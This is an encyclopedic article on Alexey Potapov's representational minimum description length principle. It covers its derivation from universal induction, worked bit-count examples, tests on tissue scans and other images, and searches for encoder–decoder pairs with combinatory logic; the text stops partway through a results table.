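# Alexey Potapov's representational minimum description length principle

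## What the principle says and how it is derived

The representational minimum description length (RMDL) principle is a rule for choosing how to describe a collection of data. Most rules of its kind compare explanations of one data set, written in a format fixed in advance. The RMDL principle also compares the formats. It adds the number of bits needed to specify a format to the number needed to write every item in that format, and selects the format with the smallest total. Alexey Potapov, a computer-vision researcher in St Petersburg, had developed the idea for image analysis by 2008. From 2012 he and Sergey Rodionov presented it to researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as a step towards a practical version of a very general but unusable theory of learning.

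### Universal induction and its practical substitute

That theory is universal induction, the prediction or explanation of data by searching all computer programs and favouring the short ones. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, present it as an answer to the old question of how anyone can reason from limited observations to a general rule. Take the data to be a string of bits, x. Every program that prints x counts as a possible explanation of it, and Solomonoff gave a program p of length l(p) the weight 2^(−l(p)), so that each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of x is the sum of these weights:

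P(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)), over all programs p with U(p) = x

U stands for the reference machine, the universal machine or programming language in which one measures program length.

Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), ignores the sum and records only the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min l(p), over all programs p with U(p) = x

Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the principle with strings of 10,000 bits. A one-line loop can print a string that repeats 0001 2,500 times. For a string that records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program is almost certainly a print command containing the whole string, which is no shorter than the string itself.

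No program can compute K(x) for every x, because some of the short candidate programs run forever and no general test can distinguish them from slow ones that will eventually print x. Grünwald adds a second obstacle, which is that K(x) depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x, but on a small sample that constant can outweigh everything else, and the choice of hypothesis may then depend on arbitrary details of syntax.

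Statisticians therefore use a simplified version, the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. In its simplest form, the two-part code, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to state the data D with its help. When fitting a curve to scattered points, for example, a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to record, while a polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors but needs many bits for its coefficients. The curve with the smallest total usually lies between these two.

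The calculation is feasible because the coding scheme covers only a restricted class of hypotheses, such as polynomials. Grünwald acknowledges that any such scheme will fail to compress some regular data. Someone also has to design the scheme, and the same hypothesis may be long in one code and short in another. Grünwald warns that a procedure based on codes that merely look reasonable is "in danger of becoming arbitrary".

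Potapov set out to close the gap between universal induction and practical MDL. In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, Potapov and Rodionov (2012) describe both as unsatisfactory. Universal induction can learn any computable regularity, but nobody can run it. Practical MDL runs well, but developers invent its coding schemes by hand for each task, and the resulting system can learn only what its scheme covers.

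### From machine vision to AGI

A 2007 article by Potapov in the *Journal of Optical Technology* had already treated feedback between the levels of a vision system in terms of information. The RMDL principle dates from 2008. *Using multiple video-information representations in automatic image-analysis systems* (Potapov, 2012) cites two early papers on it from that year, one for a meeting on optical sensing and artificial vision in St Petersburg on 12–15 May and the other in a Russian engineering journal. By November, *Comparative analysis of structural representations of images* (Potapov, 2008) called the principle "proposed earlier". Potapov then meant it as a measure of invariance, that is, of how well a way of describing images holds up when the lighting, viewpoint or sensor changes.

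*Investigation of OCT Images Descriptions on the Base of Representational MDL Principle*, a 2009 conference paper on medical images by Gurov and Potapov, gives the derivation. Potapov and Rodionov presented a fuller version with the same steps at the 2012 AGI conference.

### The derivation

Start with a single item x and its shortest program. Cut the program in two, and call the first piece μ and the second δ. Read μ as the program proper, which holds whatever is regular in x (the model), and δ as the input that μ works on, which holds the rest (the noise). Then

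K(x) = min over μ of [ l(μ) + K(x|μ) ]

where K(x|μ) is the length of the shortest δ from which μ produces x. The right-hand side has the form of the two-part code. It also resembles Bayes's rule: if one treats a length of k bits as a probability of 2^(−k), the smallest sum of lengths belongs to the model with the largest product of prior probability and fit to the data.

The algebra does not determine how to divide a program into model and noise, since a 100-bit program has the same length whether the model takes up 10 bits or 90. Potapov and Rodionov concede that this separation is "somewhat arbitrary" here, though useful in practice.

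The next step brings in many items. An image-analysis program meets images one at a time and describes each without looking at the others. Universal induction would look for one program that prints the entire series x₁x₂…xₙ. The two approaches give very different totals:

Σ K(xᵢ) ≫ K(x₁x₂…xₙ)

Items from one source have much in common. A program for the whole series contains the common part once, while separate programs must each repeat it or omit it. The "much greater than" sign (≫) is a claim about the data people usually encounter. Gurov and Potapov wrote the more cautious ≥, and the two sides are nearly equal for unrelated coin-toss strings, which have no shared structure to extract.

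Where there is shared structure, the remedy is to take it out of the separate programs, state it once as a program S, and let every item's description assume it:

K(x₁x₂…xₙ) ≈ min over S of [ l(S) + Σ K(xᵢ|S) ] ≪ Σ K(xᵢ)

This is the central equation of the theory. Potapov and Rodionov later used the term "mass induction" for finding one shared S and a separate description for each item.

The definition of a representation follows from it. A program S is a representation of a set of items on the machine U if, for every item x in the set, there is at least one string y such that U(Sy) = x. The string y is the description of x, and it may again consist of a model μ and noise δ. S is therefore a decoder that rebuilds each item from its description.

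This definition matches what the vision scientist David Marr meant by "representation" less closely than Potapov and Rodionov suggest, since they consider the match exact. Marr meant a formal system for making certain information explicit, together with an account of how the system does so, and that account goes from the image to the description. S goes from the description to the image, so anyone who has only S must search for y. Much of Potapov and Rodionov's later work dealt with the amount of computation this search requires.

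The principle has two clauses.

1. Within a given representation, the best model of an item is the one that minimises the length of the model plus the length of the item when described with that model.
2. For a given set of items, the best representation is the one that minimises its own length plus the summed lengths of the items' shortest descriptions.

The first clause is ordinary MDL with the coding scheme held fixed. The second, Potapov's addition, evaluates the scheme itself. According to Grünwald, early work on MDL also used the principle to choose a code for hypotheses, but the aim was to minimise the worst case over all possible data. Potapov's clause depends only on the items actually collected, so a representation can be tuned to aerial photographs without having to handle other kinds of data.

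### A worked example

Suppose that the items are 16-bit strings in which the second half repeats the first, such as 0110100101101001. Let S be a program of 50 bits that reads eight bits and prints them twice. Each description is then eight bits long. Without S, the cheapest course for a single string is to write out its 16 bits, since a private copy of the doubling program would bring the cost to 58. (Only 256 such strings exist, so a large collection will contain repeats. If the strings come at random and their order matters, each still needs its eight bits.)

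| Number of strings | Bits with S | Bits without S |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 6 | 98 | 96 |
| 7 | 106 | 112 |
| 1,000 | 8,050 | 16,000 |

S shortens the total description only when there are at least seven strings. With five, the second clause rejects the doubling program even though the regularity is real, because five strings are too little evidence to justify a 50-bit rule. MDL protects against overfitting a single data set in the same way; here the protection applies to a representation shared by many strings.

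Gurov and Potapov also use a quicker test: they call one representation superior to another if it gives a shorter description of every image in the set. This test can mislead because it leaves out the length of the representation itself. In the example, the doubling program wins even with five strings, because it describes each string in eight bits instead of 16 and its own 50 bits aren't counted. The test is safe when the set is large or when the rival representations are about equally long, as Gurov and Potapov assumed for their medical images.

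The example also shows why S is more than a third part added to a two-part code when there are many strings to describe. Potapov and Rodionov grant that a three-part code for a single string can always be rearranged into two parts, and with one doubled string it makes no difference whether the doubling rule belongs to S or to μ. But each string has its own model, so a doubling rule placed in the model would have to be repeated in every description, and a thousand strings would take 58,000 bits instead of 8,050. In Potapov and Rodionov's terms, S describes a class of problems and μ describes one instance of it.

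### What depends on the reference machine

All these lengths depend on U, and the choice of U is a matter of convention. Authors disagree about what to require of it. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal* (2025) distinguishes optimal machines, whose shortest programs are never longer than another machine's by more than a constant, from machines that are universal in Solomonoff's sense, which can run any other machine's programs once a fixed prefix is added. Potapov and Rodionov need the second kind. Let u be the prefix that makes a machine V imitate U. Then for any representation S on U, the program S′ = uS is a representation on V that rebuilds the same items from the same descriptions. If the representation is carried over in this way, the choice of machine does not affect which model is best for an item.

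The choice of machine affects the length of S, and therefore which representation is chosen. On a machine with a built-in doubling instruction, S might take five bits and shorten the total description from the first string. On a machine where doubling takes 200 bits, S would shorten the total only from the 26th string. Moving from U to V can raise the best total by at most l(u), once for the whole set, whereas complexities computed separately can each change by a different constant. The one-time increase hardly matters for a set of a thousand items, but it may decide the outcome for a set of five.

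Potapov and Rodionov see the dependence as useful. An unbiased learner needs an enormous amount of data before its starting assumptions stop mattering, and they want a learner that remains universal but is biased towards the world it will actually live in. One way to do this is to build prior knowledge into the reference machine, an idea for which they cite Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*. That paper lists subjectivity among the main features of algorithmic probability, alongside completeness, incomputability and diversity. A representation can also supply prior knowledge, and it is more flexible. There is only one reference machine, but a learner can have a different S for sight and for hearing, and can revise any of them as data come in. An individual S can also be far weaker than a universal machine. The doubling program is an example, so its shortest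 descriptions are trivial to compute by dropping the second half of the string. Finding the best S among all programs, however, is still uncomputable.

### Where the derivation is loose

The central equation is an approximation, and its error can be large. Take all 256 doubled strings in counting order, with first halves 00000000, 00000001, 00000010 and so on. Describing them with the doubling program as S takes 50 + 256 × 8 = 2,098 bits. A program for the whole series needs only the doubling rule and a counter, perhaps 100 bits. No other choice of S would remove this error, because 256 different items need 256 different descriptions, and descriptions that mark their own ends must then average at least eight bits. The shorter program uses the regularity in the order of the items, which S cannot use.

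The RMDL total can exceed the complexity of the whole series but can hardly fall below it, because S, the descriptions and a short loop to feed them in make up a program for the series. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that even within a good representation, separate descriptions will still share information about large-scale regularities. They address this by treating the descriptions as new data and compressing them with a higher-level representation.

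They also acknowledge that the derivation assumes the data are already divided into items. A vision system receives its images one by one and has to treat them separately anyway. But a general agent's history does not come already divided, so the sum over i has no obvious meaning until something has chosen the pieces.

The definition of a representation is much weaker than the principle, since it requires only that every item have some description. A program that copies its input to its output meets this requirement for any data, because each item serves as its own description. Gurov and Potapov call this program the "simplest (and useless)" representation. A program that stores the items in a table and takes a row number as the description also qualifies. Only the second clause, which counts bits, can distinguish an informative format from an empty one. For the thousand doubled strings,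 copying takes about 16,000 bits, a table of all 256 possible strings with eight-bit row numbers takes at least 4,096 + 8,000 = 12,096, and doubling takes 8,050. For five strings, however, copying gives the shortest total. How good the result is therefore depends on the sample and the list of candidates.

### One description or many

The last simplification is in the first step. Solomonoff's probability adds up the contributions of every program that prints the data, while K(x) counts only the shortest. The RMDL principle discards alternatives twice, keeping a single representation and then a single description of each item. Rathmanner and Hutter trace the two approaches to Epicurus, who advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and William of Occam, who advised discarding all but the simplest.

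Using only the shortest program loses little when assigning a probability to a finished string. By Leonid Levin's theorem, the length of the shortest program for x, K(x), equals the negative logarithm of the summed probability of all programs that produce x, up to a constant. The loss can be larger in prediction, which depends on how the weight is divided among the possible continuations. Suppose the shortest program consistent with the data has 20 bits and predicts a 0 next, while three others of 21 bits each predict a 1. The three together outweigh the shortest by three to two, so summing over all four gives a 1 a probability of 60 per cent. In *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, which sets out to extend Levin's theorem, Vitányi (2012) gives a related warning that the theorem has no conditional version under the classic definition of conditional probability.

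In the 2012 conference paper *Differences between Kolmogorov Complexity and Solomonoff Probability*, Potapov, Svitenkov and Vinogradov estimated how accurately one can predict a time series from the single best model and from an average over several. They concluded that using multiple models is essential to artificial general intelligence and that designers should not give this up "without necessity". This conclusion is in tension with the representational minimum description length (RMDL) principle, which selects one representation and one description. Potapov and Rodionov call MDL "a rough approximation" of algorithmic probability. They say the RMDL principle could be extended to the full sum that defines this probability, but they keep the basic version for simplicity.

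Potapov made this extension in other papers. In his 2012 article on multiple representations, he argues that the best decisions in recognition or prediction require several representations at once, each giving an alternative description of the same image, and he derives a "representational algorithmic-probability criterion" for choosing the set. *Метод предсказания на основе алгоритмической вероятности в задаче восстановления изображений* (Potapov, Shcherbakov and Zhdanov, 2013) uses algorithmic probability to fill in lost regions of images, which is a prediction task.

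Later theory suggests that a single well-chosen model need not do so badly. Milovanov's *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences* (2020), also circulated as *Prediction and MDL for Infinite Sequences* (2020), studies a predictor that bases each new bit on the one probability distribution that best explains the string so far, choosing afresh for every string. The paper proves that the expected sum of squared errors stays bounded, as it does for Solomonoff's predictor. It also stays bounded along every individual Martin-Löf random sequence. This weakens the case against single models in the long run, but it gives no direct support to the RMDL principle, because Milovanov's predictor can change its explanation at every bit and need not fix one format for a whole collection of items.

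## Tests on images and other data

No computer can search all programs for the best representation, so a test of the principle needs a short list of candidates and a formula for the description length in each. Gurov and Potapov supplied both in their 2009 study of optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to image the inner layers of tissue without cutting it. OCT scans are hard to interpret by common sense because they form differently from the images people are used to seeing. Most automatic methods of the time relied on features picked by hand for one type of tissue or disease. Gurov and Potapov wanted an impartial way to decide which form of description suits the scans.

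### Three representations of a scan

The simplest candidate, the pixel representation, treats the brightness of every pixel as an independent draw from a single distribution. The length of a description of image f is then

L₀(f) = |G| H(f) + N log₂ N

where |G| is the number of pixels and N the number of different brightness values. H(f) is the entropy of the brightness values, the average number of bits per pixel in an ideal code that gives common values short codewords and rare values long ones. It is zero for an image of one uniform shade and eight for an image with 256 equally common shades. The last term pays for the table of codewords, which a decoder needs in order to read the rest.

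The region representation divides the image into regions G₁, …, G_d, gives each its own brightness distribution, and pays for the borders:

L₁(f) = Σ [ |Gᵢ| H(fᵢ) + N log₂ N + |δGᵢ| log₂ 8 ]

Here |δGᵢ| is the number of points on the border of region i. Each border point lies in one of eight directions from the previous one, so each point takes three bits to encode.

The trend representation also uses regions, but it fits a smooth function to the brightness in each region and encodes only the residuals rᵢ, the differences between the function and the actual pixels:

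L₂(f) = Σ [ |Gᵢ| H(rᵢ) + N log₂ N + |δGᵢ| log₂ 8 + (mᵢ/2) log₂ |Gᵢ| ]

The new last term is the number of bits needed to encode the function's mᵢ parameters. A sloping plane has three parameters, which take about 18 bits in a region of 5,000 pixels. Using the plane therefore shortens the total description if it lowers the entropy by as little as 0.004 bits per pixel.

These formulas give the length of a description for a given set of regions. Gurov and Potapov chose the regions with a merging algorithm, which starts with many small regions and repeatedly joins the pair whose union saves the most bits. The codeword tables are a strong reason to merge, because every region needs one and each takes 2,048 bits with 256 brightness values. The region and trend representations have different formulas, so the algorithm divides the same scan differently under each. It doesn't guarantee the shortest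 description, since a merger that saves the most bits at one step may prevent a better division later. The lengths that Gurov and Potapov report are therefore upper limits on the true minimum.

### A black-and-white example

A square image whose left half is black and right half is white has two equally common brightness values, so the pixel representation needs one bit per pixel plus two bits for the table. At 100 by 100 pixels, that makes 10,002 bits.

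In the region representation, each half has a single brightness, so its entropy is zero and its pixels take no bits to encode. Each half measures 100 by 50 pixels and has 296 border points, which take 888 bits. The two borders and two tables, at two bits per table, take 1,780 bits in total, less than a fifth of the number needed to list the pixels.

At 10 by 10 pixels the result reverses, and the pixel representation is shorter, at 102 bits. Each half has 26 border points, so the region representation needs 160 bits, 156 for borders and four for tables.

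| Image side (pixels) | Pixel representation (bits) | Region representation (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 102 | 160 |
| 16 | 258 | 268 |
| 18 | 326 | 304 |
| 100 | 10,002 | 1,780 |

The number of pixels grows with the square of the image's side, while the length of the borders grows only in proportion to the side, so segmentation shortens the description of larger images. With these formulas, it starts to do so at a side of 18 pixels.

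That threshold results largely from a crude border code. The code records the dividing line twice, once for each half, and also records the outer edge of the image, which the decoder could work out from the image size. A code that recorded only the dividing line would describe the 10-by-10 image in about 40 bits, so segmentation would give the shorter description there too. As in ordinary MDL, the design of the code can affect which description is shortest.

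### Results on tissue scans

Gurov and Potapov reported the bit counts for five scans. The first two show layered tissue from the cervix, and the other three contain small inclusions as well as layers.

| Scan | Pixels (bits) | Regions (bits) | Regions with trend (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212,204 | 184,672 | 175,096 |
| 2 | 231,201 | 212,268 | 207,864 |
| 3 | 235,566 | 219,641 | 215,066 |
| 4 | 236,421 | 213,105 | 206,204 |
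| 5 | 225,355 | 199,267 | 194,743 |

On the first scan, using regions shortened the description by 13 per cent, and adding the trend shortened it by another 5 per cent. The three representations ranked in the same order on all 20 scans that Gurov and Potapov tested. On average, the region representation was better than the pixel representation by a factor of 1.10, and the trend representation was better than the region one by a factor of 1.03.

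This ranking is plausible because tissue absorbs light, so a uniform layer looks darker with depth. The region representation favours areas of constant brightness and tends to split a fading layer into several false ones, whereas a fitted trend can cover the whole layer. The regions also ran horizontally, as tissue layers do, although the algorithm does not assume this orientation.

The comparison leaves out the lengths of the representations themselves, but this probably doesn't change the result. On the five printed scans alone, the trend saves almost 30,000 bits over plain regions, far more than the few extra lines of code needed to evaluate a plane would add.

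The medical evidence is weaker. Gurov and Potapov judged the segmentations by eye, calling them "visually plausible", and did not compare them with layer boundaries marked by a pathologist. They also suggest, but did not test, that description length could help identify a type of tissue. One would prepare a representation for each type and see which gives the shortest description of a new scan.

In the abstract of a second OCT study, *Investigation of Image Representations in Optical Coherent Tomography Using Information Criteria*, Volynsky, Gurov and Potapov make the stronger claim that the RMDL criterion agrees with expert judgement of the segmentations. The body of the article contains no expert ratings or measure of agreement, and they acknowledge there that identifying the detected regions requires expert knowledge.

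On the 30 scans in that article, Potapov and colleagues again found descriptions about 10 per cent shorter with regions than without. The trend helped only on scans that the instrument had not already corrected for absorption, and it made the segmentation worse on corrected scans. Regions shortened the description of a sheet of paper by 18 per cent and that of a plant leaf by 7.5 per cent, but the "layers" in the paper were artefacts. The microscope scans with four beams focused at different depths, and it had joined their signals imperfectly. A short description is therefore evidence of regularity in the image, but that regularity may come from the instrument.

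### Aerial, radar and indoor images

Potapov's November 2008 comparison tested whether one representation was best for every kind of image, which would leave little need for a rule to choose between them. It used three collections: aerial and satellite photographs, radar images, and indoor scenes. The formulas were nearly the same as in the OCT work, with a six-parameter curved surface as the trend. The comparison also included a representation that describes each region with Gabor functions, which are wave patterns that fade out away from their centre and suit natural textures. The table gives the reduction in average description length.

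| Change of representation | Aerial | Radar | Indoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pixels to regions | 16.3% | 3.2% | 28.7% |
| From regions to regions with a trend | 1.5% | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| From regions to regions with Gabor functions | 5.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

Representing an image as regions gave a shorter description than treating its pixels as independent for every image, but the best refinement depended on the collection. The trend shortened the descriptions of all the indoor scenes, where light falls off smoothly across walls, but only 57 per cent of the aerial photographs. Gabor functions shortened the descriptions of all the aerial photographs but only 28 per cent of the indoor scenes.

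The figures support choosing a representation to suit the environment, but they don't show that a whole collection needs a single refinement. A larger representation could specify for each region whether to use a constant, a trend or Gabor functions. This would add less than two bits per region and might work better than using any one of the three throughout.

Potapov treated contours, the lines that bound the regions, in the same way. The baseline used three bits for every contour point. The alternatives cut a contour into segments and described each with a curve from a fixed alphabet, encoding the type of curve, its parameters and the remaining deviations. Straight lines shortened the descriptions by 19 per cent for aerial and radar images and by 32 per cent for indoor scenes. Adding circular arcs and other second-order curves saved a further 15 to 21 per cent. Adding third-order curves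 made the descriptions 0.6 or 0.7 per cent longer, probably because a larger alphabet requires more bits to identify each element and the new curves rarely saved enough bits to compensate. Potapov obtained almost the same pattern from contours extracted with a standard edge filter, so the result doesn't depend on one segmentation algorithm.

### A test on human perception

The same kind of calculation can predict what people notice. In the early twentieth century, Gestalt psychologists proposed "laws" of perceptual grouping, such as that people tend to see similar elements, or elements along a smooth curve, as belonging together. The laws are qualitative and do not specify which grouping people will see when two laws conflict. In *Quantitative description of the laws of perceptual grouping*, Potapov and Petrochenko (2008) proposed comparing groupings under different laws by the number of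 bits each grouping saves.

They showed people a row of short elements, followed by two cluttered images for one second each, and asked which image contained the row. They varied the number of elements in the row, n, their scatter around the line, σ_c, and the range of their orientations, ψ. Describing the row as a group saves

ΔL = n [ log₂(σ_r/σ_c) + log₂(φ/ψ) ] bits

where σ_r is the average distance between elements in the background and φ is the range of their orientations. The background had σ_r = 32 and φ = π. A row of five elements with a scatter of 8 and an orientation range of π/4 therefore saves 5 × (2 + 2) = 20 bits.

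When Potapov and Petrochenko plotted the error rate against ΔL, the points fell on one curve. Rows with different combinations of number of elements, scatter and orientation gave similar error rates if they saved the same number of bits. The direction of the effect is weaker evidence, because more elements and tidier alignment would make a row easier to find under almost any theory.

The experiment used a fixed representation and one simple kind of pattern, whose parameters the participants knew in advance. The result therefore supports the principle's first clause, that description length measures grouping within a given representation, but the experiment did not test the choice of representation. Potapov and Petrochenko also built a program that groups elements by the same criterion, and it found the hidden rows. They did not compare its error rate with the participants' because the participants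 had so little time to look.

### Learned features

Potapov considered it an advantage that one can calculate the criterion without specifying what the descriptions are for, but a saving in bits may not improve recognition or measurement. In *New paradigm of learnable computer vision algorithms*, Potapov, Malyshev and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing this on a practical task, matching points between images. Programs usually match points in two photographs of a scene by computing a numerical summary, or feature, of the area around each point. The researchers treated the rule for computing features as a representation and optimised it for a particular environment.

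According to the paper's abstract, the learned features outperformed some popular hand-designed methods, including SURF (Speeded-Up Robust Features), a standard choice at the time. According to slides from a later tutorial by Potapov, the training set consisted of points that a hand-designed method had already matched, and different environments produced different features. On new images from the same environment, the learned features correctly matched about half of the cases in which the hand-designed ones had failed. This is better evidence of usefulness than bit counts alone. However, the slides do not give the number of cases in which the learned features failed and the hand-designed ones succeeded, so readers cannot calculate the net gain.

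### Neural networks

Potapov and Peterson (2012) extended the principle from images to time series and robot control in *A Representational MDL Framework for Improving Learning Power of Neural Network Formalisms*. An artificial neural network is a set of simple units joined by weighted connections, and a formalism is a rule for which units and connections a network may contain. Under the principle, the formalism is the representation, a particular network is the model, and its prediction errors are the noise.

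The abstract describes a new formalism that starts from linear recurrent networks, in which signals can loop back and each unit only adds up its weighted inputs. It adds nonlinear "synapse to synapse" connections, which run from one connection to another. Potapov and Peterson say that these networks can represent most elementary functions, whereas classical networks cannot, and that this makes such functions easier to learn from data. A search procedure then optimises the architecture.

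The numerical results come from the tutorial slides. A network with four neurons, 11 ordinary connections and two second-order ones forecast yearly sunspot numbers with a mean squared error of 220, or a typical error of about 15 in the sunspot number. This was close to the best of the other methods, for which the slides list typical mean squared errors of 214 to 625. Models with shorter descriptions made better short-term forecasts only on average, and Potapov endorses the view that squared error is a poor measure of how well a model captures the dynamics of a series. That may be right, but discounting it removes the main outside check on the description lengths.

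Recent research also uses description length to keep neural networks from memorising their training data. The usual remedy, regularisation, adds a penalty for large weights. But a small weight can hold a lot of information if it has enough decimal places, and in principle a single weight could store an entire training text. Description length counts the bits needed to write the network down, so it penalises those extra decimal places too.

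In *Minimum Description Length for Regularization and Generalization in Neural Networks*, a master's thesis in linguistics at Tel Aviv University, Abudy (2025) asks how to choose between hypotheses when the data set and the representational framework are given. Ordinary MDL and the first clause of the RMDL principle address the same question. Potapov and Peterson also wanted to choose the framework. A single series such as the sunspot record cannot show whether this extra step helps, just as a single doubled string could not. Testing it would require a set of different series that share one formalism.

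## Searching for representations and descriptions efficiently

In the image studies, people supplied both the candidate representations and the algorithms that computed the descriptions. A universal learner would have to find both by itself, but the RMDL criterion only ranks candidates that a search has already produced. Potapov and Rodionov addressed this search problem in *Making Universal Induction Efficient by Specialization*, published in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014).

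### Three ways to search

A learner can't run programs one at a time, starting with the shortest, because some never stop. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a share of the computing time proportional to 2^(−l(p)), where l(p) is its length in bits. A program that never stops uses only its own share. One that needs T steps finishes after about 2^(l(p)) × T steps of total work, so finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about a billion steps. Each additional bit doubles the work. Because the total also depends on running time, the method may return a fast program before a shorter but slower one.

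Potapov and Rodionov compare three ways to do mass induction, the search for a shared decoder S and a description yᵢ of each item. Joint search treats the decoder and all the descriptions as one long program. RSearch ("representation search") takes a candidate decoder and looks for each item's description separately. SS'-Search looks for the decoder together with an encoder S', a program that maps an item directly to its description.

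The table shows the number of candidates for ten items, with a decoder and an encoder of 10 bits each.

| Method | Candidates to try | With 8-bit descriptions | With 40-bit descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint search | 2^(l(S)) × product of all 2^(l(yᵢ)) | 2^90, or about 10^27 | 2^410, or about 10^123 |
| RSearch | 2^(l(S)) × sum of all 2^(l(yᵢ)) | 2.6 million | 10^16 |
| SS'-Search | 2^(l(S) + l(S')) | 1 million | 1 million |

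RSearch is faster than joint search because it finds each description separately, just as opening ten small combination locks one after another is easier than opening a single lock with all their dials. SS'-Search doesn't search for descriptions, so their length doesn't affect how much computation it needs, but it depends on the encoder being short. With ten 8-bit descriptions, RSearch already takes less computation than SS'-Search if the encoder is 12 bits long.

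Potapov and Rodionov expect descriptions to be longer than encoders in most perception tasks, because sensory data contain noise that no program can compress. The tissue scans support this. Their descriptions took around 200,000 bits each, and trying all 2^200,000 candidates was impossible. Gurov and Potapov's merging algorithm was in effect a hand-written encoder. Potapov and Rodionov consider the main advantage of an encoder to be that each later item takes one run of S' instead of a new search.

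An encoder alone would not be enough, because description length does not measure lost information. A program that turns every image into a single 0 gives very short descriptions, but nobody could recover the images from them. Adding a decoder makes it possible to check for this loss by testing whether S(S'(x)) = x. Potapov and Rodionov liken the pair to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it, and describe SS'-Search as a generalisation of autoencoders to all computable representations.

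### Encoders as specialized searches

The theory behind the encoder comes from specialization, which means rewriting a program for one fixed value of an input so that it runs faster on the remaining inputs. A program that computes xⁿ needs a loop, for example, but its version for n = 2 can just multiply x by x. A specializer, spec, is a program that does this rewriting. For a program p with inputs a and b,

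spec(p, a)(b) = p(a, b), for every b

Khudobakhshov (2013) applied the idea to artificial general intelligence in *Metacomputations and Program-Based Knowledge Representation*. On this view, a narrow AI system is a general one specialized to a particular problem. Specialization saves time if rewriting the general system and running the result takes less time than running the general system. This condition is easier to meet in mass induction, where one rewriting serves many items. For example, if a general search takes 60 seconds per item, the specialized program takes one second per item and the rewriting takes ten minutes, specialization saves time when there are at least 11 items.

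Potapov and Rodionov apply specialization to MSearch(S, x), the part of RSearch that looks for the shortest y with S(y) = x. For a fixed decoder S, they define S' = spec(MSearch, S). By the definition of a specializer, S'(x) = MSearch(S, x) for every item x, so S(S'(x)) = x and S' gives each item its shortest description. This is their first theorem, and it identifies the ideal encoder with a specialized form of universal induction.

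The reverse equation, S'(S(y)) = y, need not hold. For example, a decoder might read a flag bit, then read eight bits and print them twice if the flag is 0, or read 16 bits and print them unchanged if it is 1. The string 0110100101101001 then has two descriptions, one of nine bits and one of 17. The encoder always returns the nine-bit one, even if the string was decoded from the 17-bit one.

A second theorem shows that specializing the specializer itself to MSearch produces a program that takes any decoder and returns its encoder.

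Neither theorem shows how to build such a program. They specify only the encoder's output, so MSearch with S written into it satisfies them, even though it still tries every possible description. A useful specializer would have to remove that exponential search. Potapov and Rodionov acknowledge that traditional techniques guarantee only a linear speed-up. A tenfold speed-up offsets little more than three bits of description length. Other techniques sometimes achieve exponential speed-ups, but not reliably, and no algorithm can find the best specialization in general. The decoder is also unknown at the start. SS'-Search therefore searches for the encoder and decoder directly, without a specializer, and uses the theorem as a test that each pair must pass.

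### Programs built from combinators

To try this out, Potapov and Rodionov needed a programming language simple enough to search. They had already studied one, combinatory logic, in a paper for the 2013 AGI conference, *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators*. Its programs have no variables. They consist of symbols called combinators, each with a rule for rearranging whatever follows it. Two combinators are enough to express any computable function:

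K x y → x

S x y z → x z (y z)

This S is a symbol of the language, not the representation S, so the two programs in a pair are called the decoder and the encoder below. Adding the digits 0 and 1 to the language lets an expression produce a string. For example, the rule for S turns S10(01) into 1(01)(0(01)), and removing the brackets gives 101001.

Potapov and Rodionov searched for expressions with genetic programming, a method modelled on natural selection. It starts with random programs, 2,000 in most of these tests. In each round it makes new programs by swapping parts between two existing ones, deleting a part or changing a symbol, and it keeps those that reproduce the target with the fewest errors and symbols. Combinatory logic suits this method because any swap produces a valid expression.

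The choice of combinators largely decided what the search found. With only S and K, and a target of 80 zeros, about 27 per cent of runs found an expression that prints zeros forever. After Potapov and Rodionov added four more combinators (I, C, B and W), every run found one within a few tens of rounds, even from a shorter target. The solution was SWW(B0). It uses the rules W x y → x y y and B x y z → x (y z):

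SWW(B0) → W(B0)(W(B0)) → B0(W(B0))(W(B0)) → 0(W(B0)(W(B0)))

The last expression is a 0 followed by a copy of the second expression, so the zeros never end.

A larger set was sometimes worse. Another target was an irregular 25-bit string followed by its own first 20 bits. The search reproduced it in every run with S and K, but in only about 60 per cent of runs with the six combinators. Potapov and Rodionov conclude that nobody can choose the best set in advance, because it depends on both the task and the search method. In theory, the reference machine affects which program is shortest, and in these experiments it also affected whether the search found a short program at all.

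### Finding the encoder and decoder together

The 2014 experiments used nine combinators and compared RSearch with SS'-Search, again with genetic programming. One set contained six-digit strings with mirror symmetry, such as 159951 and 248842. RSearch failed on it completely, while SS'-Search found the encoder JKK and the decoder B(S(BST))M. These use three further rules:

J a b c d → a b (a d c)

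M x → x x

T x y → y x

The encoder reduces 159951 to its last three distinct positions in three steps.

| Expression | Next rule |
|---|---|
| JKK159951 | J |
| KK(K51)9951 | K |
| K9951 | K |
| 951 | finished |

The decoder rebuilds the string from 951.

| Expression | Next rule |
|---|---|
| B(S(BST))M951 | B |
| S(BST)(M9)51 | S |
| BST5(M95)1 | B |
| S(T5)(M95)1 | S |
| T51(M951) | T |
| 15(M951) | M |
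| 15(9951) | remove the brackets |
| 159951 | finished |

These steps don't depend on which digits the string contains, so the encoder and decoder work for every six-digit string with mirror symmetry, including strings outside the training set. Comparing the decoder's output with the original string also shows when a description is wrong. For example, the encoder turns 123456 into 356, from which the decoder builds 653356 instead of the original.

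Potapov and Rodionov report four other sets on which at least one method had some success.

| Strings | RSearch | SS'-Search |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of 11100101 | Decoder 1110, description 0101 | Decoder W110010, description 1 |
| 16 random strings that start with 0 | No exact solution | Encoder CK removes the 0, decoder 0 restores it |
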